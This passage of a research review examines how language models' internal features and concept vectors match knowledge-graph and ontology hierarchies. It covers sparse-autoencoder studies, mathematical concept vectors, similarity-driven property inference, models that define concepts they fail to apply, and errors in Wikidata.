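Another way to compare features with graph concepts is to find the graph properties shared by the examples that activate a feature. d'Aquin and Klochko, in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, automate this with decision trees. For each feature, they take the 20 items with the highest activation and the 20 with the lowest, and look up the items' properties in a knowledge graph. They train a small tree of yes-or-no questions to separate the two groups. The tree's accuracy measures how well the graph describes the feature, and its questions give an approximate definition of the feature.

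Their main test used a specialist graph of materials and chemical elements, and a network that predicts a material's formation energy from its atomic structure. The network is not a language model. With one question per tree, the average precision in the seven layers tested was between 0.78 and 0.84 for sparse autoencoder features and between 0.74 and 0.81 for the network's raw activations. A self-organizing map, which groups similar activations into clusters, did better than the autoencoder in six of the seven layers.

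The autoencoder's advantage over raw activations is small and may partly come from selection. d'Aquin and Klochko averaged the 16 best trees for each method and layer, and they had three times as many units to choose from with the autoencoder as with the raw activations. With only 40 items and many properties, some one-question trees will also score well by luck. Fitting trees to shuffled labels would show how often that happens.

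In a smaller example, the same researchers classified painters' biographies with the language model DistilBERT and looked up the painters in DBpedia. They described one cluster in a self-organizing map using a tree with several questions, first about socialist realism, then about the painter's period and connection to Romania. The tree's precision was 92.5%. A cluster can therefore match a combination of properties well even if the graph has no single node for that combination.

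### AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measured how widely an ordinary autoencoder spreads one relation across its features. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The ontology had six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each question, such as "Where was Angela Maddox Gates born?", was about one of these relations.

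For each relation, they calculated the share Bₖ of the average activation that falls on feature k. The effective number of features is

exp(−Σ Bₖ ln Bₖ)

If four features have equal shares, the effective number is 4. If one feature has 90% and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.7. In the ordinary autoencoder, it ranged from hundreds to thousands per relation, depending on the layer, and no single feature had more than a tiny share.

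These numbers probably exaggerate how fragmented the relations are. The measure counts every feature active during questions about birth cities, including features for names, question marks or questions in general. A relation could have one very specific feature and still get a high number because of the others. A better test would first subtract the activity that all six kinds of question share.

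AlignSAE adds one reserved feature, or slot, for each relation to 10,000 ordinary features. After a first phase of training on reconstruction, the second phase adds three terms to the loss:

- an alignment term, which is low when the slot for the question's relation is the most active of the six
- a decorrelation term, which penalises correlations between the slots and the ordinary features
- an answer term, which is low when the slot's activation helps a small auxiliary network predict the first token of the answer.

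The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

At layer 6 of 12, the right slot was the most active for every test question in familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions in new wording. At layer 0, it was the most active for only 23.8% of questions in familiar wording, compared with about 17% for guessing. The effective number of features fell to about 1. But the paper's formula for this number covers only the six slots, so the result can't exceed 6, while the ordinary autoencoder's figures must come from a much larger set, so the two may not be comparable.

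To test whether the slots affect answers, Yang and colleagues swapped one relation for another. For example, they asked about a person's birth date and added the direction of the "university" slot to the activation. They counted the swap as a success only if GPT-2 then named that person's university. The slot doesn't contain the university's name, so the model still had to retrieve it from its weights.

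At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 84.7% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The paper gives a headline figure of 94.8%, but its detailed results support 84.7%. At strength 2, about three-quarters of the failures still produced the right kind of answer, such as a university the person had not attended.

Removing each term of the loss in turn shows that success at identifying a relation and success at controlling it do not always occur together. The table gives layer 6 results at the best strength for each version.

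| Version | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment term | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No decorrelation term | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer term | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the decorrelation term, the slots usually identified the relation, but swapping them hardly ever changed the answer, perhaps because the ordinary features also carried the information. Without the answer term, the slots identified relations no better than guessing. Swaps still often worked, but they needed a strength of 100 instead of 2.

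A harder test combined two relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots identified the correct relation out of 20 at both steps every time, but swaps succeeded in only 7.86% of cases, compared with 1.5 to 2.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second answer depends on information from many earlier tokens, which an edit to one token in one layer can't redirect. While the two-step model was training, its slots also came to identify the relations well before the model could answer new questions correctly.

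AlignSAE can learn larger sets of relations. With 91 relations from the knowledge graph Freebase, it chose the right slot for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wording or people, compared with about 1% for guessing.

The one-to-one match comes from the labels, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that GPT-2's activations contain enough information to assign a relation to one slot, but not that GPT-2 represented each relation with a single feature before the slots were trained.

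### Do features form a hierarchy?

Even if every node had its own feature, the features might not behave like a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements for a hierarchy and tested six kinds of autoencoder. They used only visual data, with activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from image patches in the multimodal model Gemma 4 E2B, with no text prompt. Their results may not apply to features that autoencoders learn from text.

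| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| A feature has a clear meaning | The images that activate it resemble each other |
| A child is more specific than its parent | The child's images resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Siblings are related | Their strongest images are similar on average |
| A child implies its parent | The parent is active whenever the child is |
| A parent is at least as strong as its child | The parent has the higher strength when both are active |
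| A parent often appears with a child | At least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | The two strengths have a positive rank correlation |

The fourth requirement is closest to subsumption. Its activation-implication score is

P(parent active | child active)

If the "owl" feature is active on 100 images and "animal" is active on 60 of them, the score is 0.6, and absorption may explain the other 40. The last requirement tests for a milder problem that Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. They correlate the parent's strength with that of its strongest child across all images in which at least one child is active. Suppose "owl" has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 on three images while "animal" has 3, 2 and 1. Both features are active on every image, so the implication score is perfect, but the correlation is −1.

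In most of the autoencoders, features aren't marked as parents or children, so Grandien and colleagues built a graph from activations on 500,000 captioned web images and tested it on other images. They linked a child to a parent if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred when the parent was also active.

This rule largely guarantees a high implication score. It also excludes the clearest cases of absorption, because an "owl" feature that keeps the "animal" feature from activating would never be linked to it, so the score can't measure how common hard absorption is. When the researchers drew the links with a different similarity measure, the implication scores fell substantially.

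In the standard autoencoder trained on CLIP, about a third of the 6,144 features entered the graph. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar, so the features formed sensible groups. But parents were often weaker than their children, and the strengths of the two were poorly correlated. Most of the graphs had only two levels.

The best results came from an autoencoder that has to rebuild each activation several times, with between 64 and 6,144 active features. Its graph had 3,341 features and up to six levels, and parents appeared with their children more often. The deeper levels added less than this suggests, because the features there were about equally specific. About 1,700 features may also have been redundant, because each was active with its closest sibling more than half the time that either was active.

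Another design built the hierarchy into the autoencoder, with 361 parents and 16 children for each. Parents and children were active together as intended, but many of the children had no clear meaning, and nearly all the children were less specific than their parents by the study's measure. In every design that produced a graph on CLIP, the average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive, but many groups had negative correlations. Results were similar for the other two models.

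Grandien and colleagues checked some of their measures on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. By their measure of specificity, children were more specific than their parents in 94% of the links, so the measure seems to track a human hierarchy. The features themselves were sometimes organized on other principles. One group in CLIP put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables together under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions. WordNet would put these meanings in separate synsets. Another group placed eggs under chickens, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Such links fit the study's definition of a child as a more specific aspect of its parent, which is looser than "is a".

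### Matching ontologies through features

Features can be useful even if none matches a node exactly. Two ontologies often use different names for the same class, and a model's features can serve as a common description of both. The studies that try this compare the whole pattern of active features, so they don't need to find one feature for each class.

In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tried to remove features that reflect a prompt's language and keep those that reflect its meaning. They took 16 ontologies about academic conferences, with 867 classes and 174 known matches between them. A program turned each class into a line of text, such as "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper". The researchers machine-translated these lines into French and Chinese, then ran all three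 versions through Gemma 2 2B and its public autoencoders. For each class, they kept only the features that were active in both the English text and its translation, and averaged their strengths.

In one example, for "Author", 11 features were active in English and eight in Chinese, and the researchers kept three. They then measured how similar each class was to every other and correlated the results with the known matches. The baseline used only the English text.

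| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Combining languages helped in all four cases, although only slightly for long texts in French. But the surviving features don't look like concepts. The automatic descriptions of the features for "Author" mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs, and the token "N" in a sequence. The descriptions may be wrong, or the method may keep features that are active on almost any text, since these would appear in both languages. A baseline with two English paraphrases would show whether translation is necessary or whether averaging any two versions has the same effect.

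Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, deal with such common features directly. Their method, SAE-IDF, gives a model each class with some context, such as its instances, and averages the feature strengths at the tokens of the class name. It then multiplies each feature by a weight borrowed from text search:

weight = log(N / (1 + n)), or 0 if this is negative

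N is the number of classes or other symbols in the collection, and n is the number of those that activate the feature. In a collection of 1,000 symbols, a feature active on all of them gets a weight of 0, and one active on nine gets 4.6. The method ranks possible matches by the cosine similarity between the weighted lists.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 features. Each score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which each item counts 1 if the right match comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. "Strings" compares only the text, and "activations" compares the model's ordinary activations. "Corrected" removes the average and the main direction that the activations share.

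| Task | Strings | Activations | Corrected | Unweighted features | SAE-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Conference terms, Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Conference terms, Arabic to English | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.702 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
| Cancer thesaurus to disease ontology | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
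| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

SAE-IDF beat ordinary activations on every task with this model, including tasks on code, tables and formal mathematics. It needed both the features and the rarity weights to do so. Unweighted features did worse than ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons, and a dictionary of random directions with the same rarity weights did worse than ordinary activations on every task.

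The improvement over corrected activations is much smaller, and for Chinese it disappears. With Llama 3.1 8B, corrected activations beat SAE-IDF in four of 14 comparisons, including the one on anatomy. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically to retrieve matching texts, beat the Gemma version in eight comparisons.

The weights matter because a few features are active nearly everywhere. One, described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in a large collection of text. Without weights, it was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches the researchers examined, but weighting removed it from the top five in all of them. For the Chinese word for "fee", weighting moved the right English match from 40th place to first, and 88% of the similarity then came from a feature about fees and payment structures.

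For terms from knowledge graphs and ontologies, one or two rare features usually accounted for most of a correct match. This is the best evidence among these studies that unlabelled features correspond to graph concepts, although it comes only from correct matches. In one failure, the method confused two levels of generality. It matched a term for "has first name" to "has name", of which it would be a subproperty in an ontology, because the same feature contributed most to both matches.

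The test is also easier than real ontology matching because every term has a counterpart. It doesn't show whether the method can detect when a class has no match or more than one.

### Graphs built from features

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a graph from the features instead of starting from a curated one. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma 2 model and kept features that were more characteristic of that book than of a history and a geology textbook. A language model then checked whether each feature's description fitted its examples and belonged to biology. They linked features that were often active in the same sentence, and a program used example sentences to propose labels for the links.

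In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the link weight joined features from the same chapter. When Winnicki and colleagues instead linked features active in the same chapter, the figure was 23%. They take the sentence-level result as evidence that the graph recovers the book's organisation. However, the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, which would raise the within-chapter share. They also give no outside baseline. A graph of the textbook's own words, filtered the same way, would show how much of the structure comes from the model and how much from the text.

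The textbook graph's link weights are also better suited to topics than to taxonomies. The weight between two features is the number of sentences in which both are active divided by the number in which at least one is. Suppose "animal" is active in 100 sentences and "owl" is active in only ten of those. The weight is 10/100, or 0.1, even though "animal" is active every time "owl" is. The activation-implication score would be 1 from owl to animal and 0.1 in the other direction. The textbook graph therefore gives a weak link to a pair that fits subsumption perfectly, and it can't show which feature is more general.

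## Where do models' concepts depart from formal definitions?

Everyday classes have loose boundaries, so when a model disagrees with WordNet about one, it is often hard to say which is right. Mathematics provides a clearer test because its definitions are exact. In open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the usual kind of concept vector reflects how closely two mathematical concepts are related, but not which one includes the other. Two of these models still distinguish objects that meet a definition from objects that nearly meet it, so much of the apparent departure comes from how researchers build the vectors. The evidence that models themselves depart from definitions is better outside mathematics, where similarity affects which members of a class they treat as inheriting its properties.

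### A graph of mathematical definitions

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) studies 201 mathematical concepts. They include 101 structures, such as groups and metric spaces, and 18 specific objects, such as the integers and S3. The rest are techniques, constructions, properties and theorems.

The structures form an inclusion graph. Each structure links to every more general structure that includes it, unless the link already follows from others. For example, "abelian group" links to "group". The graph is not a tree, since 22 structures have several parents. The distance between two structures is the smallest number of links between them, ignoring direction.

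To build the vectors, Gangloff had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write up to 90 short texts about each concept without naming it, although 38% of the texts named it anyway. Another model read the texts, and its activation at the last token represented each one. The vector for concept c is

v_c = μ_c − μ̄

where μ_c is the mean activation over the texts about c, and μ̄ is the average of these means over all concepts. Subtracting this average removes what all mathematical texts share. When Gangloff subtracted the mean of a single set of general mathematical texts instead, vectors for different concepts had average cosines of 0.68 to 0.79, so they pointed in nearly the same direction.

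The study repeats every test of the model's concept vectors with vectors built from simple word statistics. A program represents each text by its words and pairs of consecutive words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and compresses the result to 512 numbers. It then computes concept vectors from these numbers with the same formula used for the model's vectors. If the word-based vectors do as well as the model's, the model's result may reflect only the vocabulary of the texts.

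Word statistics separated texts about a concept from other texts better than the models' vectors did. Their AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the models across most layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because word statistics use the whole text and the vectors use one token. Averaging activations over all tokens raised the models' AUC to between 0.95 and 0.97.

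### Distance without direction

If concept vectors respected inclusion, texts about abelian groups would score high on the vector for "group". Gangloff measures this with a ratio:

r(c → d) = (v_c · v_d) / D_d

The numerator is the average score of texts about c on the vector for d, and D_d is the average score of d's own texts. The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high as d's own texts, and 0 if they score no higher than an average mathematical text.

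The ratio averaged 0.72 to 0.85 from a concept to its parent and 0.52 to 0.59 to an ancestor two links away. Either inclusion or closeness alone could produce this pattern. In the seven-node tree, for example, organism and fish are both two links from bird, but only organism includes bird. The containment test therefore compares an ancestor with unrelated structures at the same distance, which is always three links or more. The direction test checks whether the ratio is higher from a concept to its ancestor than from the ancestor to the concept.

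The table gives layer 16 results for 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors. Chance is 0.5, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals. DeepSeek made the three "R1" models by training existing open models to reason.

| Source of vectors | Direction | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
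| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

Every interval includes chance, but the intervals are wide, so a weak effect remains possible. In R1-Qwen-7B, ancestors four links away had an average ratio of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for unrelated structures at that distance. The results do rule out the strong effect that a faithful copy of the graph would produce. Results were similar with texts from Wikipedia and with Park and colleagues' method of estimating vectors, which did not produce hierarchical orthogonality here.

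Word statistics also account for the part that does match. Ratios computed from word statistics fall with distance too, and once Gangloff removed what those statistics predict, the models' ratios no longer fell with distance. This agrees with Nava and Wyart's finding that word counts alone can produce much of the geometry of a hierarchy.

The formula makes the direction result less surprising. The dot product v_c · v_d is the same in either order, so when it is positive, the two ratios differ only because D_c and D_d differ. These are roughly the squared lengths of the two vectors. The test can therefore detect direction only if broader concepts tend to have shorter vectors, and a model could represent the direction of every link without this being true.

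The vectors also don't combine the way definitions do. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, so its vector might be a weighted sum of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 structures, the best such sums explained about 20% of the vector (R² of 0.2), compared with 12 to 17% for randomly chosen concepts. Gangloff also compared pairs of structures that differ by the same requirement. For example, going from monoid to group adds inverses, and so does going from ring to division ring. The average cosine between such steps was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 14 structures and 21 pairs, and they don't test whether the vectors combine in some nonlinear way.

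### The same models recognise near misses

A second set of experiments tested whether the models distinguish a class from its parent. It used 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", built from the 18 objects and six phrasings. Near misses, such as S3 for "abelian group", account for 264 of them. Gangloff trained a linear probe to predict from the activation at the last token whether a statement is true. To test each structure, he used a probe trained only on statements about other structures, so it could not have learned from labels which objects are, for example, abelian groups.

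The probe separated near misses from true members with an AUC of about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B. The same probe fitted to word counts scored 0.20, well below chance. In a stricter test with pairs such as the integers and S3, where only the integers are an abelian group, the probe was right in all 72 comparisons for the larger model and in 66 or 68 for the smaller one, depending on the layer. The probe could not have succeeded by learning that some objects belong to many structures, because a version given only the object scored 0.41 to 0.43.

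These results show that the models work out whether an object belongs to a structure when given a sentence about it. They don't show that a model represents "abelian group" as a type of "group", because the probe predicts whether a whole statement is true, and the statements relate objects to structures rather than one structure to another. Comparing "every field is a ring" with "every ring is a field" would better test whether the models represent the direction of links.

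The ordinary concept vectors were poor at identifying which objects belong to a concept, with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.67, no better than word statistics. Texts about S3 scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, probably because S3 is a standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss commutativity. Negation also had little effect on the scores, with "The integers are not a field" scoring much like "The integers are a field". These vectors seem to measure what a text is about rather than what is true of the objects in it.

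Gangloff then built vectors from other inputs. The "statement" vector for a structure is the mean activation over true statements such as "x is an abelian group", minus the mean over false ones. The "question" vector uses questions such as "Is x an abelian group?" and takes the activation at the object's name. The structure's name comes later in the question, so this activation contains only what the model has retrieved about the object. The table shows AUC for R1-Qwen-32B, with statement and question vectors built without the scored object.

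| Tested on | Ordinary vector | Statement vector | Question vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

R1-Qwen-32B distinguishes abelian groups from other groups, but a researcher who measured only the ordinary vectors might have missed this. In other studies, a gap between concept vectors and a curated graph may also come from the measurement method. Before attributing such a gap to the model, researchers need to show that a different method finds it too.

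The better vectors only partly solve the problem. Like a probe, they use labels for which objects belong to each structure, which the ordinary vectors don't use. The new versions also change the texts, the token and the contrast all at once, so it isn't clear which change matters most. On texts about the objects, neither version got more than two of the six closest contrasts right.

### Steering mathematical concepts

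Researchers often check a concept vector by steering with it, and the mathematical vectors did poorly on this test too. Gangloff found that adding the vector for a parent concept in R1-Qwen-32B had the expected effect on the model's activations only at strengths of about 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. Above that range, the model's text became incoherent.

Even within it, steering hardly changed the text. A separate model compared steered and unsteered answers to prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?" and detected almost no difference in how much they were about the concept. It did detect a difference when Gangloff inserted one sentence about the concept that never named it, although this changed the activations less than steering did. Steering had a clearer effect when the concept was already relevant. In texts by R1-Qwen-7B about a narrower concept, it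 raised the use of the parent concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words.

A likely reason is that the direction that identifies a concept differs from the direction that makes the model write its name. The median cosine between the two was 0.02 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.01 in R1-Qwen-32B. Vectors for emotions such as joy and anger averaged 0.06 and 0.09 in the same two models, and they promoted the emotions' names much more strongly. Weak steering is therefore poor evidence that a vector is unrelated to its concept. The main comparison used only 12 parent-child pairs, so the limits of the useful range are approximate.

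### Similarity and inheritance

In a curated graph, every kind of bird equally inherits a property stored at "bird". In 1998, however, the psychologist Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins, which are more typical birds, than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four open models for the same effect. It asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The word is invented so that a model can't rely on facts from its training. The test used 2,016 true pairs of a class and a member, and the same number of false pairs, half with high similarity and half with low. One of the two similarity measures is based on which of three objects people picked as the odd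 one out. On that measure, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

The models mostly followed the taxonomy, extending the property to members and withholding it from non-members in 79 to 85% of cases. But their probability of answering "yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. These correlations partly reflect the taxonomy, since members tend to resemble their class more than non-members do, but Rodriguez and colleagues still found the effect when they looked at members and non-members separately. The correlations were weaker (0.26 to 0.42) with the other similarity measure, which comes from word-sense vectors.

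To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method learns to rotate the activation space so that one part carries a chosen piece of information, in this case whether the second thing is a kind of the first. They then copied that part from one prompt to another. Copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". As a control, they repeated the training with irrelevant words in place of "yes" and "no", and the success rate was always lower.

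The method was trained on a balanced set of pairs and then tested on the hard cases, which are members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. The table uses the measure based on people's choices.

| Model | Correct answers | Successful swaps, balanced cases | Successful swaps, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
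| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. A simpler reading of the same drop is that swaps carry over mistakes the models already make. A swap counts as successful only if the new answer agrees with the taxonomy, so if a model already judges that bees inherit properties from birds, a perfect swap will count as a failure. Either way, similarity affects the information the model uses to answer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and the answers alone.

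Some graded answers may not be errors. "Birds are daxable" has the same form as "birds fly", which people accept even though penguins don't fly. A graded answer about penguins may therefore match how an English speaker would interpret the sentence. An ontology's subclass axiom has no exceptions, so a fairer test would use "every bird is daxable". The answers about bees are more clearly errors, because bees are not birds.

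Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found a related problem in how systems based on language models judge whether events are plausible. The systems' conclusions about an event were not consistent across the levels of a semantic hierarchy. This work first appeared in 2021, so it concerns much older models.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

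A model that can state a definition may not use it. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues call this kind of failure a "potemkin", after the sham Potemkin villages, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels examples as valid or invalid. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can rule out every mistaken interpretation a person might have. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation still differs from the correct one. An exam designed for people would then overestimate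 what the model understands.

The researchers tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of tasks that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about whether a given example fit the concept about 28% of the time. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

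A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling but mistakenly halves all three rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled. Its more important objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding in people too. This weakens the claim that the failures are unlike any human's, but the models still define concepts better than they apply them. The size of that gap is less certain for psychology, where the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum and the correct labels depended on experts' judgment.

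Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no outside labels. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in about 2%. These are the raw rates, which the paper doubles in its reported scores. This kind of incoherence therefore varies widely between models and may be much rarer in current ones.

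Newer models can still describe a word correctly but fail to use what they know about it. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests models on recently coined Chinese words. In one category, Kimi-K2.5 described the word correctly but could not recover the expression it came from in 38.9% of results, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same in 57.1%. But a word's origin usually isn't part of its definition, so the models may simply not know the origin.

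### Four kinds of divergence

A wrong answer about a concept can come from at least four kinds of divergence, and each needs different test cases.

| Divergence | Example | Cases that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Every animal is a bird | True links with the classes swapped |
| Blurred boundary | A bee inherits the properties of birds | Similar non-members and untypical members |
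| Wrong word sense | "Oak" is a surname, not a tree | Ambiguous or locally redefined words |
| Missing defining condition | Any group counts as abelian | Near misses that fail one condition |

The example of oak comes from Miyashita (2026), in *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2*. F2 is the arithmetic of 0 and 1. The method trains a small network to turn a model's activation for each concept into 2,048 zeros and ones, which stand for features. A narrower concept should have all the features of a broader one, plus some of its own. If "animal" were 1100, "bird" could be 1110, and every 1 in the first would also be in the second. The reverse fails, so the code can represent direction. (One formula in the paper states the inclusion the wrong way round, but the score used for testing follows the order described here.)

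The method was trained on 42 pairs and tested on 15 new ones. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B did best, getting 14 of the 15 right (93%) with a prompt about formal hierarchies. Answering "yes" every time would score 60%. With only 15 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to almost 100%. The false pairs were easy, such as "a robin is a mineral". None was a reversed link or close to being true, so the score is weak evidence about whether the activations encode the direction of a link.

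"An oak is a tree" failed at the final layer in every model and condition. Miyashita attributes this to the many uses of "Oak" in place names and surnames, which would mix several meanings in one activation. This is plausible, but adding botanical context helped only partly, and the lack of plants in the training pairs could also explain the failure. Testing less ambiguous trees would help separate the two explanations.

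Much stronger models can make word-sense errors when a document gives a familiar word its own meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list. GPT-5.6-terra correctly answered a question about a similar name outside the list only when it was given that definition.

GPT-6 Astra answered questions about an invented vocabulary for two businesses without seeing the definitions. It was wrong 36.5% of the time on common words that had been redefined, 12.7% on invented words, and 4.2% on words used in their usual sense. In a separate test that stated a new meaning in the prompt, it followed that meaning on 99.8% of items, so the main problem was missing information rather than an inability to apply a definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 70% to 97% with the source's definitions,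 but only to 71% with definitions it wrote from its own knowledge. A language model drafted the answer keys, and some may be wrong.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested for missing conditions using 4,618 definitions from an international standard. They made a false version of each, usually by deleting a qualifying phrase and otherwise by replacing key words. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets a neural network's structure and training, and the false version leaves out the neural network.

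Most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught subtly altered, false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6, the exception, often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Some rejections may be reasonable, because a definition can look incomplete outside its standard. Deleting a phrase also doesn't always make a definition false. The results concern how models judge definitions, and a model that notices a missing condition in a written definition might still ignore it when classifying an example.

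A single mistake usually fits more than one kind of divergence. If a model classifies S3 as abelian, it may have dropped the condition that the order of multiplication makes no difference, or it may be relying on how often S3 appears in discussions of abelian groups. Testing many groups can help distinguish the two. A model that has dropped the condition should misclassify all non-abelian groups about equally often, while one that relies on association should misclassify familiar ones such as S3 more often than obscure ones.

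## When a model and a curated graph disagree, which is wrong?

In most comparisons so far, researchers have treated the curated graph as correct. But the people who build these graphs make mistakes, fall behind events and choose categories to suit a purpose. A disagreement therefore has at least four possible explanations. The model may be wrong, or the graph may be wrong or out of date. Both may be right, if their categories serve different purposes or differ in level of detail. Or researchers may have matched a word to the wrong node, so that the model's answer and the graph's entry concern different things.

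### Errors in Wikidata and SNOMED CT

In March 2024, Wikidata's links implied that every city is a mathematical object. In *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) traced these links from city to spatial entity, then to geometric object and mathematical object. They also found cycles, such as one in which an axiom is a first principle, a first principle is a principle, and a principle is an axiom. A model that denied that cities are mathematical objects would be marked wrong if scored against this version of the graph.

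Doğan and Patel-Schneider checked Wikidata against its own disjointness statements and, in August 2024, counted about 10 million cases in which a class or an individual item came under two disjoint classes. Most of these cases inherited the problem from a more general class, so they looked for the most general class with each problem and found 14,480 such classes. A single mistake explained 10,656 of them. Wikidata used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract, and for a physical molecule, so thousands of classes of gene came under both "abstract entity" and "concrete object". Researchers who counted each of these as a separate disagreement between a language model and Wikidata would count the same modelling decision more than 10,000 times.

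A graph's rules can be wrong too. Wikidata divided vehicles into disjoint classes for land, water, air and space, so a seaplane could not be both a water vehicle and an air vehicle. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes repairs to individual entries from repairs to the rules or the class hierarchy. Repairing a rule or the hierarchy can remove many violations at once.

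How much of Wikidata is wrong depends on the standard. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, repeatedly sampled 100 entities from each of six domains. In most domains, at least 40% had structural problems, and in fields such as genetics and geography, between 80% and nearly 100% did. But their test counts almost any entity that is both an instance and a subclass as a problem, even if both links make sense. They argue that "risk" is a better term than error, because many real things fit several categories. Wikidata also has gaps, which partly explains why only 43% of the subjects in GPT-4.1's own graph appear there.

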